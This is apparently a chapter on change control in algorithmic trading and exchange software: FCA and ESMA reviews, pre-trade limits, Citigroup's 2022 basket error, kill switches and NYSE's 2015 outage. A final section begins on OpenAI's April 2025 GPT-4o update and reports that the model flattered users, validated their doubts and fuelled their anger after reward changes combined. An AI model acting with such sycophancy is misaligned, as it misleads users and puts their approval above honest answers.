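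One figure is not enough, because a retrained algorithm might hold the same positions as before but cancel its orders ten times as often. The firm would also need to compare the number of orders, the share cancelled and the losses for each replayed day separately, because opposite changes can offset each other in an average. A large difference does not prove a fault, since a model that adapts to changing markets should move away from an old copy. It does mean that the old test results no longer describe the algorithm in use.

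RTS 6 requires the firm's compliance staff to have at least a general understanding of how its algorithms work, and ESMA infers from this that a firm must be able to explain how AI affects its algorithms' decisions. A comparison of positions can show compliance staff that the retrained component leads to larger purchases in a falling market, but not why. RTS 6 does not mention AI specifically, and the EU's AI Act does not currently treat algorithmic trading as a high-risk use.

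### What supervisors found

The FCA's 2025 review covered ten firms, ranging from small to large. FCA staff read each firm's latest self-assessment and validation report, requested more data and met the firms.

Practice had improved since a similar review in 2018. Most firms had formal deployment procedures and ran the conformance tests that Article 6 requires, and some ran many more tests than the venue asked for. Many reviewed a long-established algorithm as thoroughly as a new one before using it in a new market. Some firms quickly added each new episode of market stress to their simulations.

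The weaknesses were mainly in documentation and the depth of testing. Some firms had out-of-date policies or unclear procedures for testing and release. Some had no clear written definition of a material change, or gave their boards no information about deployments. Without a written definition, two programmers can classify the same change differently, and nobody can show afterwards which of them broke the policy.

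Some simulations were unsophisticated or seemed to cover too few market conditions. Other firms tested their algorithms but had no formal testing policy. Poorly defined conformance procedures sometimes led to poor records. During testing, some firms concentrated on whether an algorithm worked and gave less thought to possible misconduct, such as market abuse, than they did once it was trading.

Firms that bought algorithms from vendors relied on the vendors' simulations, and some had a limited understanding of how the software had been developed. Some self-assessments omitted whole subjects, including IT outsourcing and training for compliance staff.

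The FCA reported that these problems affected "some" firms but gave no counts, so the review cannot show how common they are. The review also started from documents that the firms had written about themselves, so it is better evidence about their procedures than about how many significant changes they released without a proper test, which it does not estimate. The FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), a reply to a freedom of information request, states that the regulator had required attestations, which are formal confirmations of progress, from only two of the firms and had made no further data requests since completing the review.

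The FCA's sample did not include banks, but some of them have had trouble too. *FCA warns banks over trading controls and T+1 settlement risks* (Jakubowski, 2026) reported in November that the FCA had told wholesale banks to strengthen their algorithmic trading controls. The FCA had identified failures that led to unintended trading positions and to gaps in monitoring that the banks had not detected.

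A sudden crash in Nordic share prices in 2022 prompted ESMA and the EU's national supervisors to examine firms' pre-trade controls in 2024. Most firms had these controls, but their practices often differed and were not always robust. ESMA drew on this review for its 2026 briefing.

### The British version of the rules

Britain kept RTS 6 when it left the EU and had not replaced it by mid-2026. The FCA's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), in the regulator's online Handbook, has the same requirements for changing an algorithm as the EU original. In October 2025 the FCA amended Article 9, on the yearly self-assessment, but only to replace references to EU law with British ones and to adjust some wording.

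No replacement for RTS 6 appears to be close. The FCA's *Regulatory Initiatives Grid* (2026), a two-year timetable published in May, lists the wholesale-market projects that the FCA leads. They include reforms to short selling and transaction reporting but no new version of RTS 6. In July the FCA proposed moving parts of two related standards into its own rulebook and abolishing a third. The three are RTS 1, RTS 7 and RTS 8, according to a law firm's summary, A&O Shearman's *UK FCA consults on equity market transparency and considers market structure developments* (2026). The FCA expects to publish its final policy in the first half of 2027.

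ESMA's briefing is addressed to firms and supervisors in the EU. The FCA's 2025 review describes how firms define a material change but does not give a definition, so a British firm has to write its own.

### The risk of under-reporting

Each firm decides for itself whether a change is material, with no numerical threshold to apply, and it saves time and money by deciding that a change is not. The principle of proportionality also allows firms with simpler businesses to test less. Critics can reasonably object that these rules together reward firms for under-reporting changes. The record-keeping duty in Article 5 makes the problem worse because it covers only material changes, so a change wrongly classed as minor may never appear in the records that a supervisor reads.

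How firms define a strategy can also affect how a change is judged. ESMA recognises that if a firm treats its trading in many instruments and venues as one strategy, a change that transforms its behaviour in a single market could look small. Another firm might claim to have thousands of strategies, too many for a supervisor to follow. ESMA therefore defines a strategy as decision logic that pursues a defined trading objective by itself, and it expects firms to be able to test each strategy and distinguish it from the others.

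ESMA still lets firms apply the rules proportionately but tries to make them justify how they do so. It expects more extensive testing from firms with highly complex algorithms. Firms should keep their testing documents complete and up to date so that supervisors can assess them. In the yearly self-assessment, a firm should indicate whether it complies with each article of RTS 6 and clearly explain why. Supervisors should check that the risk management function leads the self-assessment and that senior management approves it, which makes it harder for a trading desk to assess itself.

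This is a partial answer. The wide definition helps because a firm needs a reason, before releasing an untested change, to think that it could not affect behaviour. The firm can no longer excuse the change by pointing out that nothing went wrong. But almost any edit to a trading algorithm might affect something, so firms will still set a threshold for testing, and ESMA does not tell them where to set it. ESMA's briefing is also non-binding, and firms do not have to explain why they depart from it.

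Two practices from the FCA's review would do more to prevent or catch changes wrongly classed as minor. The first is to have a senior manager approve every change. This removes much of the incentive to call a change minor, though a manager who approves hundreds of trivial edits may stop reading them closely. The second is to retest a random sample of minor changes. If a firm made 400 "minor" changes in a year, retested 20 at random and found that three had altered the algorithm's behaviour, it could expect about 60 such changes among the 400 and would have good reason to tighten its definition of "minor".

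## Limits and kill switches on live orders, and Citigroup's error of May 2022

A firm that releases a faulty change can still avoid a large loss if automatic limits stop the bad orders before they reach the market. A limit of €1 million per order blocks a €5 million order whether it came from a programming bug, a retrained model or a typing mistake, even if the firm has not noticed the problem.

### What each control measures

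Three articles of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (RTS 6) govern orders once an algorithm is trading. Article 15 lists five pre-trade controls, Article 16 requires real-time monitoring, and Article 12 requires kill functionality.

| Control | What it measures | When it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Price collar | The order's price against a permitted range | Before the order enters the order book |
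| Maximum order value | The order's worth in money | Before the order enters the order book |
| Maximum order volume | The number of shares or contracts | Before the order enters the order book |
| Maximum message limit | The number of orders, changes and cancellations sent | Before the firm sends an excessive number |
| Repeated-execution throttle | How many times a strategy has run | After a preset number of runs, when it disables the system |
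| Real-time monitoring | Signs of disorderly or unexpected trading | Within five seconds of the event, by alerting staff |
| Kill functionality | Nothing, since a person decides to use it | At once, by cancelling unexecuted orders |

A firm needs limits on both value and volume because each can miss errors that the other catches. An order for 200,000 shares at €0.50 is worth only €100,000, but it may exceed a day's trading in a small company's shares. An order for only 1,000 shares at €2,000 is worth €2 million.

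Price collars have to work over time as well as on each order. Suppose a collar rejects any purchase more than 5% above the latest market price. A faulty algorithm could bid 1% more each time, raising the market price with each purchase, and never breach the collar. A second collar, measured against the price ten minutes earlier, would stop it.

Message limits can be dangerous if a firm or exchange applies them to cancellations. Article 15 counts cancellations towards the limit, but a firm whose algorithm is flooding the market needs to cancel orders quickly. FIA, a trade association for the futures industry, therefore advises in its *Best Practices For Automated Trading Risk Controls And System Safeguards* (2024) that a throttle should never reject a cancellation.

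The repeated-execution throttle is the control best suited to Knight Capital's fault. After it disables a system, only a designated staff member can turn the system back on. A throttle set at 1,000 trades per parent order, several times the normal number, would have limited Knight's 212 parent orders to 212,000 trades, about 5% of the actual total.

ESMA also expects firms to apply value and volume limits to both parent and child orders, and to compare the running total of child orders with the parent order. Knight lacked that comparison. But if the parent order is wrong, the child orders can still add up to it, so the firm has to catch the mistake in the parent order.

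RTS 6 requires real-time monitoring by both the trader in charge of the algorithm and a risk function that does not report to that trader. ESMA does not consider the head of the trading desk independent enough for the second role. It also does not accept an IT department, because IT lacks the power to challenge a trader.

### Hard and soft blocks

ESMA divides the limits on individual orders into hard blocks and soft blocks. Hard blocks are compulsory, and the trader cannot override them. Soft blocks, which ESMA strongly recommends, have lower thresholds and warn the trader, who may still go ahead.

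Under ESMA's definition, a limit that the trading desk can lift is not a hard block, even if the software enforces it. Trading, risk management and compliance staff should set hard limits together, and risk management and compliance should take part in any later change. A trader cannot bypass this requirement with a colleague's consent. In exceptional circumstances, Article 15 allows a firm to override the block for a single trade, once risk management has verified the override and a designated person has authorised it.

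ESMA treats slicing a blocked order as an indirect way of overriding the limit. Suppose a firm caps orders at €20 million and blocks a sale of €60 million. If the trader re-enters it as four sales of €15 million, each one passes, but the firm still sells €60 million of shares. Algorithms routinely slice large orders for good reasons, so the firm has to distinguish the two cases, which it can do by checking the parent order before the algorithm divides it.

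Soft blocks are useful only if traders read them. ESMA recommends that traders have to take an active step to dismiss one, such as retyping the order's details. Several soft blocks in quick succession should also alert the monitoring staff.

### Citigroup, May 2, 2022

Two British regulators fined Citigroup's London trading company in 2024 over an error in May 2022 that its limits only partly contained. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA)'s *Final Notice* (2024) gives the fullest account of the morning of the error. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and large investment firms, also describes earlier problems.

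A client had asked Citigroup to sell futures on a world share index, and a trader planned to hedge part of the resulting exposure by selling a $58 million basket of European shares. The tool the desk could use to build the basket was unavailable, so the trader entered the order directly into the order management system, which accepted either a dollar value or a number of index units. The trader typed 58 million into the box for units, each of which was worth about $7,684. This created a basket of 349 stocks worth $444 billion, more than 7,600 times the intended amount.

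The trader checked the basket's value, but in a field that depended on an outside price feed. The feed was down, so the software used a price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000, close enough to the number the trader expected. Other fields on the screen showed the correct total.

The PRA identified the manual entry as the immediate cause. Neither regulator traced the error to a software release, so the case shows how Citigroup's limits and monitoring performed, not how it deployed code.

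At 8:56 a.m. a pop-up window listed 711 warnings, 65 of them hard blocks and 646 soft. The first 18 were visible without scrolling, and the trader clicked "Override soft warnings" without reading the whole list. One soft block, set at $100 million for the whole basket, should have revealed the mistake, but without price data it produced only a warning that the total could not be found. A final window then showed the value of the orders that the hard blocks had not stopped, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

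The pop-up had also failed in November 2020, when a trader on the same desk closed it and missed a warning about price limits. The trader explained that traders often saw the window because of data problems. Retyping the order, as ESMA now recommends, might not have helped in 2022 either. The trader could have typed 58 million into the same wrong box again, unless the software required a dollar value and compared it with its own calculation.

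| What happened to the basket | Stocks | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Created by mistake | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks at order entry | 58 | $248 billion |
| Not accepted by the algorithm system (missing data or closed markets) | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended after trading began | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still free to trade when the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |
| Sold before cancellation | parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

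Citigroup's controls stopped $255 billion before the algorithm started. They let through $189 billion because the hard blocks applied to each stock separately, at $2 billion or 200 million shares, so a basket could contain hundreds of orders just under those limits. Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard block on the total value of a basket since 2013, set at $4 billion by 2022, but the bank had never extended it to London. The London system also had a hard block on orders above 95% of a stock's average daily volume, but that block did not cover orders sent to the algorithms. According to the FCA, either block would have stopped the entire basket.

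The algorithm's slow pace greatly limited the damage. The trader had chosen an algorithm that spreads sales over the day, and it sold $1.4 billion in just under 14 minutes, or about $1.7 million a second. At that average rate, it passed the intended $58 million after about 34 seconds. The sales coincided with a brief fall in several European markets while the British market was closed for a public holiday. An index of European shares outside Britain fell to just over 4% below its previous close within five minutes. The FCA did not estimate how much of the fall Citigroup caused.

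Within six seconds of the start, the monitoring system had produced 284 alerts about unusually large orders, all visibly linked to one trader. But the team that normally watched these alerts was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not pass them on. Its staff phoned other trading desks and read the newswires to find out why the market was falling. A separate risk team's software filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team e-mailed the covering desk at 9:31, about 20 minutes after the trader had found the mistake and cancelled the orders, and followed up four hours later when nobody replied.

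RTS 6's five-second standard for alerts would have made little difference, because Citigroup's alerts were fast. The bank lacked someone who knew that these alerts were their responsibility and would call the trader.

The error cost Citigroup $48 million in trading losses. The FCA fined it £27,766,200 and the PRA £33,880,000, a total of about £61.6 million after a 30% discount for settling. Unlike Knight's penalty, Citigroup's fines were larger than its trading loss. The PRA's fine covered four years of weak controls as well as the error itself.

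### Limits also need change control

One of Citigroup's controls suspended trading in a stock if its price had moved too far since the order arrived. In March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, staff raised the threshold from 5% to 15%. The increase may have been sensible then, but Citigroup gave it no expiry date and did not review the threshold again until after the 2022 error. The control suspended only eight orders during the error, and the PRA concluded that the old threshold would have significantly reduced the sales.

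Traders on another Citigroup desk changed the maximum value for automatic price quotes about 985 times between January 2020 and February 2021 without the approval the bank's policy required, which they did not know they needed. Because the traders could alter this limit at will, it was not a hard block under ESMA's later definition.

A change to one control can disable another. In January 2021, Citigroup's technology staff switched off a check in its order router because another system already performed it. Because of a bug, the change also switched off the router's control on duplicate child orders. Nobody noticed until May, when the router sent about 600 orders a second for a single stock and produced more than a million before staff cancelled the parent order. The exchange spotted the problem first, because the disabled control could not send Citigroup an alert.

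Citigroup tested its controls one system at a time, so it could confirm that each worked but miss the gaps between them. The PRA wanted Citigroup to send test trades through the whole chain, from order entry to the accounts. ESMA requires firms to test pre-trade controls after any event suggesting that they are not working as designed, and expects firms to count how often each control triggers. A sudden drop to zero in the count for a duplicate check would be worth investigating.

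Within two weeks of the 2022 error, Citigroup had added a $4 billion hard block for London baskets, cut the limit per stock from $2 billion to $250 million and restored the 5% price threshold. These limits are much better at catching the largest errors than smaller ones that are still serious. If the trader had typed 500,000 units, the basket would have been worth about $3.8 billion, which is 66 times the intended trade but still below the new basket limit, though another control might have caught it. A much lower basket limit would catch more mistakes but could also block genuine client trades, which can be very large on this desk.

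### The European review of 2024

The crash of May 2022 led ESMA and national supervisors to ask whether other firms had similar gaps. They first sent questionnaires to a sample of EU investment firms, and in January 2024 ESMA announced a joint review (ESMA, 2024). *ESMA concludes CSA on pre-trade controls under MiFID II* (Regulation Tomorrow, 2025) reports that most firms had the controls, but that their practices often differed and were not always robust.

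ESMA published no count of the firms that fell short. A questionnaire alone is a weak test of whether limits work. In April 2022 Citigroup could have truthfully answered that it had hard blocks, soft blocks and real-time monitoring. A supervisor would have learned more by asking for the thresholds, the date of the last review and the largest mistaken order that could still get through.

In its 2025 review of ten trading firms, the FCA found that all had adequate pre-trade controls. Many ran them on an internal server that blocked any order that breached a limit. But some firms had not clearly assigned responsibility for the controls, and some compliance staff poorly understood how they worked.

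### The cost of stopping

A kill switch does not reverse completed trades, and it can leave a firm with half of a transaction it meant to complete.

Suppose a firm buys $100 million of share futures from a client and starts selling $100 million of the underlying shares to protect itself. Its algorithm has sold $40 million when someone activates the kill switch, which leaves the firm with $60 million of unwanted exposure. If the market then falls 4%, the firm loses $2.4 million, even if the algorithm was working correctly.

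Citigroup suffered a loss of this kind in May 2018, after an exchange rejected its orders rather than after the use of a kill switch. A client wanted to move 3.5 million shares from another bank, so Citigroup had to buy and sell that number at the closing price. The exchange rejected both orders because each exceeded its €20 million limit. Staff noticed the rejected purchase, split it in two and sent the first part, for 2 million shares, without a price limit. They did not notice the rejected sale until the closing auction had ended. The unmatched purchase pushed up the price, which fell back the next morning, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million. Its monitoring software had not shown staff that the two orders were linked.

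For these reasons RTS 6 requires more than a working kill switch. Article 12 requires the firm to know which algorithm, trader, desk or client is behind each order, so that it can cancel some orders without cancelling all of them. Article 14 also requires a written policy on when to use the switch, a plan for managing the remaining orders and positions, and yearly tests of these arrangements. The firm must also be able to shut down an algorithm without causing disorder in the market.

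Exchanges offer their own kill switches. According to CME Group's *Enforcing Kill Switch*, risk administrators on CME's futures markets can block new orders and cancel existing ones for a single connection, a trading firm or everything under a clearing firm, which guarantees its clients' trades. According to Cboe's *Kill Switch Control*, the switch on Cboe's futures exchange rejects new orders, and cancelling existing ones is optional. Trading stays blocked until the exchange's trade desk resets the switch or the system restarts for the next session. FIA notes that a switch may also let through orders that reduce risk. In the example above, that would allow the firm to sell the remaining $60 million of shares but not buy more.

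FIA regards the kill switch as a last resort, for use when other actions have failed or are not feasible. Trying those actions first can take a long time, as it did at Knight. FIA also suggests that good pre-trade controls may make the kill switch redundant, but this assumes that firms know their controls are good, which Citigroup did not.

Any kill switch, including those proposed for AI systems, therefore needs rules written in advance about who may use it and on what evidence. FIA wants exchanges to make firms name the staff authorised to use the switch, and to warn those staff on screen what it will do. It also advises that clients should not be able to reverse a broker's decision to stop their trading. FIA leaves it to judgement what evidence is needed.

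A firm could write a more specific rule, such as one telling the risk manager on duty to cancel a desk's orders if its position passes twice the usual limit and the trader cannot explain why within a minute. At its average rate, Citigroup would have made about $100 million in unwanted sales in that minute, compared with the $1.4 billion it actually made. The rule could require much stronger evidence before anyone stops trading across the whole firm, because a mistaken stop would leave many more hedges unfinished.

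## Exchanges: testing members' algorithms and updating their own software

Knight never connected its $2 million account limit to its orders, and Citigroup set some of its limits too high to help. An exchange is a separate organisation, so it can refuse or cancel a firm's orders even when the firm's own controls have failed. But exchanges also change their own software, which every member depends on. On July 8, 2015, the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) stopped trading for 3 hours and 38 minutes because of a software update.

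### Testing and policing members

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017), usually called RTS 7, sets out the EU's rules for trading venues. Article 7 requires an exchange to check a firm's controls, the qualifications of its key staff and its kill switch policy before admitting it as a member. The exchange must reassess its members every year and be ready to suspend or expel those that fall short.

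Under Article 9, members must run a conformance test before they release or substantially update an algorithm. The Amsterdam firm that wants to update its prices at every market move would run the test in an environment that the exchange provides and keeps separate from the live market. The test would cover entering, changing and cancelling orders, and what happens when the algorithm loses its market data, hits the exchange's throttle or reconnects after an interruption. The exchange reports the results only to the firm.

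Article 10 addresses the harder question of whether an algorithm could contribute to a disorderly market. The exchange must offer members a realistic simulator or a set of dummy securities to trade. The member must certify that it has tested the algorithm and explain how, but it may test elsewhere. Under the regulation's preamble, the exchange does not have to check whether the tests were adequate or what the results were. The exchange therefore confirms that an algorithm can communicate with its systems, but relies on the member's certification that it has been tested for the risk of disorder.

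The exchange has more power once orders arrive. Article 20 requires it to reject orders that breach its limits on price, value or volume. Under Article 18 it must cap the number of orders each member sends per second and be able to suspend a member on its own initiative. It must also be able to cancel a member's unexecuted orders when the member asks, when the order book contains erroneous duplicates, or after a suspension.

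An exchange's controls do not have the same faults as a member's software, which is why an exchange noticed Citigroup's duplicate orders in May 2021 before Citigroup did.

However, an exchange sees only the orders it receives, not the parent orders behind them. If the trades from Knight's faulty router had been split evenly among ten venues, for example, each would have handled about 150 a second, which might have looked like a busy morning for such a large broker. Cancelling Knight's waiting orders would have helped only briefly, because the router would have sent more. Each venue would have had to suspend Knight separately.

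Exchanges also earn fees from their members' trading, so they may hesitate to cut off a large member. Article 18 makes doing so a little easier by requiring exchanges to publish their policies on suspending members and cancelling orders, though not the exact message limits.

RTS 7 may soon change. ESMA's *Final Report on SI notification, volume cap and circuit breakers* (2025) proposed a recast version, RTS 7a, with new provisions on circuit breakers, which halt or restrain trading after sharp price moves. RTS 7a would also align the standard with DORA, the EU's law on digital resilience in finance. A 2026 European Commission act from the same package amends a different standard, RTS 3. In September 2026, the EU's legal database still listed the 2017 version of RTS 7 as in force.

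### Rules for an exchange's own updates

RTS 7's rules for an exchange's changes to its own systems are much like RTS 6's rules for a trading firm's. The exchange needs a procedure for approving updates. Before each one, it must test that the system does not behave in unintended ways, that the built-in controls work and that the system can cope with many more messages. It must have capacity for twice the highest number of messages per second of the past five years, whereas a trading firm's stress test is based on only the past six months. After a disruptive incident, the exchange should be able to resume trading within about two hours.

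The American equivalent is Regulation SCI (Systems Compliance and Integrity), which the SEC adopted in 2014 to replace a voluntary programme. It covers exchanges, clearing agencies, the largest alternative trading systems and the operators of shared market data feeds. The SEC's *Regulation Systems Compliance and Integrity* (2023) proposed extending it to large brokers, but the SEC withdrew the proposal on June 12, 2025, according to Vedder Price's *SEC Withdraws Numerous Proposed Rules*. Most brokers' order routers therefore remain outside the regulation.

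*Regulation SCI* (2014), still in force in the eCFR text of July 2026, requires an exchange to have written procedures for testing "any changes" to its systems before it puts them into use, and internal controls over those changes. Whether a change is material affects only what the exchange reports. The regulation sets no threshold for materiality and requires each exchange to write its own reasonable criteria. Every quarter the exchange must send the SEC a report on its completed, ongoing and planned material changes, but it does not need approval for them under this rule.

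An American exchange that classes a change as minor can leave it out of the report but still has to test it. In Europe, a trading firm that classes a change as minor may also avoid some of the testing. The American rule therefore gives exchanges less reason to play down a change than the European rule gives trading firms.

Regulation SCI has tighter deadlines for incidents, which it defines as disruptions, intrusions and breaches of the law or the exchange's own rules.

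| Deadline | What the exchange must do |
|---|---|
| Before any change takes effect | Test it |
| Immediately after responsible staff have reason to believe an incident has occurred | Notify the SEC |
| Promptly | Tell affected members, or all members if the incident is major |
| Within 24 hours | Send the SEC a written description |
| Within five business days of resolving the incident and closing the investigation | Send a final report, including estimated losses |
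| Within 30 days of each quarter's end | Report material changes |

If an incident has little or no effect, the exchange can skip the immediate notices. It must still keep a record, and it summarises minor disruptions and intrusions for the SEC each quarter.

### The New York Stock Exchange, July 8, 2015

NYSE's customers connected through software gateways, which passed their orders to trading units, each responsible for a group of stocks. On the evening of July 7, NYSE followed its standard practice of installing a new release on one trading unit first. The release was meant to prepare for a July 11 industry test of a new timestamp requirement for the SIP, the feed that combines quotes and trades from all the exchanges.

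When customers began connecting after 7 a.m., the gateways had trouble communicating with the updated unit. NYSE said the gateways lacked the configuration that the new release needed, according to Finextra's *Nyse blames bungled software update for outage*. Staff updated the gateways before the market opened at 9:30, but this caused new communication faults later in the morning.

Most of the later times in this table come from the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2018). The 8 a.m. alert comes from Themis Trading's *The Glitch, The Glitch, Oh The Itch* (2015), and the restart comes from AP's *NYSE* (2015).

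| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Just after 8:00 a.m. | NYSE sends its first alert to traders |
| 10:45 | Internal monitoring begins reporting lost connections, and members start to complain |
| 10:51 | Other trading venues and firms begin to bypass NYSE |
| 11:07 | Senior operations staff believe the problem is persistent |
| 11:09 | NYSE announces a technical issue |
| 11:14 | The problem has affected 22 of 25 main trading units |
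| 11:17 | Senior managers hold a conference call |
| 11:27 | The exchange's president orders a halt |
| 11:32 | The halt takes effect |
| 3:10 p.m. | Trading resumes |

The first alert might have seemed minor. Fortune's *NYSE back online* (2015) reported that day that it was a notice that NYSE would shut down certain gateways and that the problem would probably affect a "subset" of stocks. The later warnings were much stronger. The halt came 47 minutes after the first internal alerts at 10:45. Senior managers met after 32 minutes, then took ten minutes to decide and five to carry out the decision.

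Managers had no standard for how many lost connections should lead to a halt. NYSE could also have suspended only the affected stocks, which would have helped more early on than at 11:14, when most were affected. It later adopted standards for judging when customers' connections are too poor for trading to continue.

To recover, NYSE cancelled most open orders, restarted the gateways and switched to backup trading units, according to the trader alert described in SC Magazine's *NYSE provides additional info on recent trade-halting ‘configuration issue’*. The cancelled orders included those waiting for the closing auction. NYSE kept orders that customers had marked good until cancelled, as it announced in Mondo Visione's *NYSE/NYSE MKT* (2015).

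### How a partial rollout spread the fault

NYSE began its staged rollout with one trading unit, about 4% of the total, but the problems affected 88% of units. The units shared gateways, so a repair made for one unit affected the others.

During a partial rollout, old and new versions have to work together. NYSE had four combinations to consider.

| | Gateway before the repair | Gateway after the repair |
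|---|---|---|
| **Trading unit with old software** | Normal trading before the update | Most units on July 8, with lost connections from 10:45 a.m. |
| **Trading unit with new software** | One unit on July 8, with connection problems after 7 a.m. | The intended combination after a full rollout |

The SEC did not identify the technical cause. But NYSE had put the new release on only one unit, so at least 21 of the 22 affected units were presumably running the old software. A test of the new unit with the new gateways would have missed both of the morning's problems. To find them, NYSE would have had to test the new unit with the old gateways and the old units with the new gateways. The second combination existed only because staff repaired the gateways in a hurry.

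With hindsight, NYSE may have been able to make a smaller repair by restoring the old software on the one updated unit and leaving the gateways alone. At Knight, removing the new code made matters worse, so neither going back nor going forward is always safer. Staff at both firms changed parts that were working, namely Knight's seven good servers and the gateways that served NYSE's other 24 units. A team choosing between repairs can ask how many working parts each one would change.

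### The SEC's penalties

In March 2018, NYSE and two sister exchanges agreed to pay $14 million to settle five matters, without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. The charge over July 8 concerned how NYSE labelled its quotes, not the software release. American rules generally required brokers and exchanges to respect the best prices quoted elsewhere, but only if those quotes were automated, meaning an incoming order could trade against them at once. NYSE kept labelling its quotes "automated" while many customers could not reach them. The SEC found that this was negligent misrepresentation, although the exchanges' share of market data revenue for those 47 minutes was only about $9,000.

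Exchanges did not have to comply with Regulation SCI until November 2015. If the rule had applied earlier, and NYSE had classified the July release as material, the planned release could have appeared in a report due by April 30. The report would have given the SEC a date and a description, but probably not enough detail to reveal a missing gateway configuration.

The first charge brought under Regulation SCI was part of the settlement and concerned backup systems (SEC, 2018). For about a year after the regulation's compliance date, NYSE would have had to rely on the backup systems of its sister exchange, NYSE Arca, in a widespread disruption.

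The rule was fully in effect by January 2023, when NYSE made a mistake during overnight maintenance. The SEC's *Order Instituting Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2026) describes how staff started the backup trading system and later tried to shut it down, but sent the commands to the main system, which was already off. An automatic check of the backup then failed. Staff thought they knew why and marked the check as resolved without a full investigation or a supervisor's approval.

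The backup was still running when the main system started, and it sent out quotes with a price of zero for 2,824 stocks. Another NYSE system then recorded those stocks as having already had their opening auctions, which set the first prices of the day. Staff discovered the running backup at about 1:48 a.m., shut it down and restarted the main system, which erased the false information. But nobody had cleared the same information from the other system, which then sent it to the main system again.

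At 9:30 a.m. NYSE skipped the auctions for those stocks, about 83% of its listings. Its public status page read "NORMAL" at 9:48, and staff did not learn of the missed auctions until 10:09. NYSE and other exchanges eventually undid more than 4,000 trades, and NYSE paid members over $5.77 million for their losses.

As in Knight's rollback, staff had restored the software but not the information it would receive. NYSE's main system now keeps its own record of auctions, and a second person must approve any decision to override a failed check. The SEC fined NYSE $9 million, partly because it had no written procedure for monitoring whether auctions had taken place. Regulation SCI had required monitoring for years, but NYSE monitored only whether each stock was open for trading.

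### Halting when customers can go elsewhere

The halt on July 8, 2015, caused much less disruption than its length suggests. SEC chair White said in *Statement on NYSE* (2015) that NYSE's stocks continued to trade normally on other venues. Flanagan estimated in *NYSE Outage Draws Scrutiny* (2015) that NYSE handled about a third or less of American share trading. Flanagan also quoted Georgetown University professor James Angel, who saw the day as evidence that other exchanges "pick up the slack". Less optimistic observers thought the outage was a sign of deeper problems in the market's structure and that later outages might be worse.

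If an exchange handles a third of all trading and nine-tenths of its orders move elsewhere when it halts, only about 3% of the market's orders are stuck. If none of its orders can move, 33% are stuck. An exchange whose orders can mostly move elsewhere can reasonably halt on weaker evidence, because a mistaken halt harms its customers less.

This depends on other venues being able to keep working. In August 2013, a failure of the securities information processor (SIP) run by Nasdaq, another exchange, led to a trading halt on every venue. Themis Trading drew this contrast at the time. Many exchanges relied on the same feed, so customers could not avoid the problem by switching exchanges.

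A badly executed halt can also stop trading on the other exchanges that members could have used instead. On March 31, 2015, a software loop at NYSE Arca sent 212 million unwanted messages to its market data system. Staff decided to suspend 134 securities on Arca alone, but they followed the wrong procedure in their operating manual and stopped trading in those securities on all exchanges. They corrected the mistake after about 20 minutes. Arca later rewrote the manual to distinguish clearly between the two kinds of halt.

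Some functions have no ready substitute even when other exchanges are open. A stock's main exchange runs the closing auction, which sets the official price that investment funds use to value their holdings. Regulation SCI counts openings and closings on the main exchange as "critical", along with other functions that have few or no alternatives. After a widespread disruption, exchanges must plan to restore critical systems within two hours, but may plan to resume other trading as late as the next business day.

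In July 2015 NYSE restarted trading 50 minutes before the close, which then ran normally. Earlier that year, on the afternoon of March 31, Arca's data feed was still impaired, so the exchange ran its closing auctions without first publishing the usual information about unmatched orders. At least eight heavily traded funds closed the quarter at prices well away from the value of the shares they held. Arca then joined an industry project that allowed exchanges to run closing auctions for one another and set a time of day by which an exchange with problems must decide whether to hand over its auctions.

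## OpenAI's GPT-4o update and rollback, April 2025

NYSE installed its July 2015 release on one trading unit before the others, and OpenAI similarly tried its April 2025 update to GPT-4o on a small number of users first. Those users liked it. Within two days of the full release, OpenAI could see that the new version was flattering users, validating their doubts and fuelling their anger, a fault AI researchers call sycophancy. In a short first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. On May 2 it published a longer account of how it had built, reviewed and withdrawn the update.

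### How harmless changes combined

OpenAI had several improvements ready that spring. One made more use of user feedback, another concerned memory (ChatGPT's ability to draw on a user's earlier conversations), and a third added newer training data. Staff tested each change separately, found that it looked beneficial, and then combined the changes into a single model.

The feedback change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down is useful because it usually means something went wrong with an answer, but users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. The relative weight of each reward signal shapes the model's behaviour, and OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check".

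As an invented example of how this could happen, suppose a user shows the model a weak business plan, and the model can reply frankly or with praise. Under the old training, the frank reply scores 10 points more than the flattering one. The feedback signal cuts that lead by 5 points, and two other changes cut it by 4 and 3.

| Changes included | Frank reply's lead | Reply that training favours |
|---|---|---|
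| None | 10 | Frank |
| Feedback signal only | 5 | Frank |
| Second change only | 6 | Frank |
| Third change only | 7 | Frank |
| All three | −2 | Flattering |

With only one of the three changes, the frank reply still scores higher than the flattering one, so a tester who reads the model's answers may notice almost nothing. When all three are combined, the flattering reply scores higher, and training pushes the model towards flattery.

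Real reward signals may not add up as neatly as in this example, and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reported a simpler diagnosis from the teams that examined the update, who concluded that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. The two explanations are compatible. In the example, the feedback signal hurts the frank reply most, but removing any one of the three changes would make that reply rank first again.

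Testing every combination in advance is rarely practical. Ten changes can be combined in 1,023 ways, and each combination would need its own training run. Developers can use fewer runs by measuring how much each change alone reduces the frank reply's lead. In the example, the three separate tests would have shown losses of 5, 4 and 3 points, a sign that the combined loss might exceed the original 10-point lead. This only works if the developer has already decided to measure flattery.

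OpenAI's release tests did not cover flattery. OpenAI did evaluate the combined model before release, so the interaction between the changes explains how the fault arose but not why OpenAI missed it.

### What each review stage showed

The update went through four kinds of check.

| Stage | What OpenAI looked at | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
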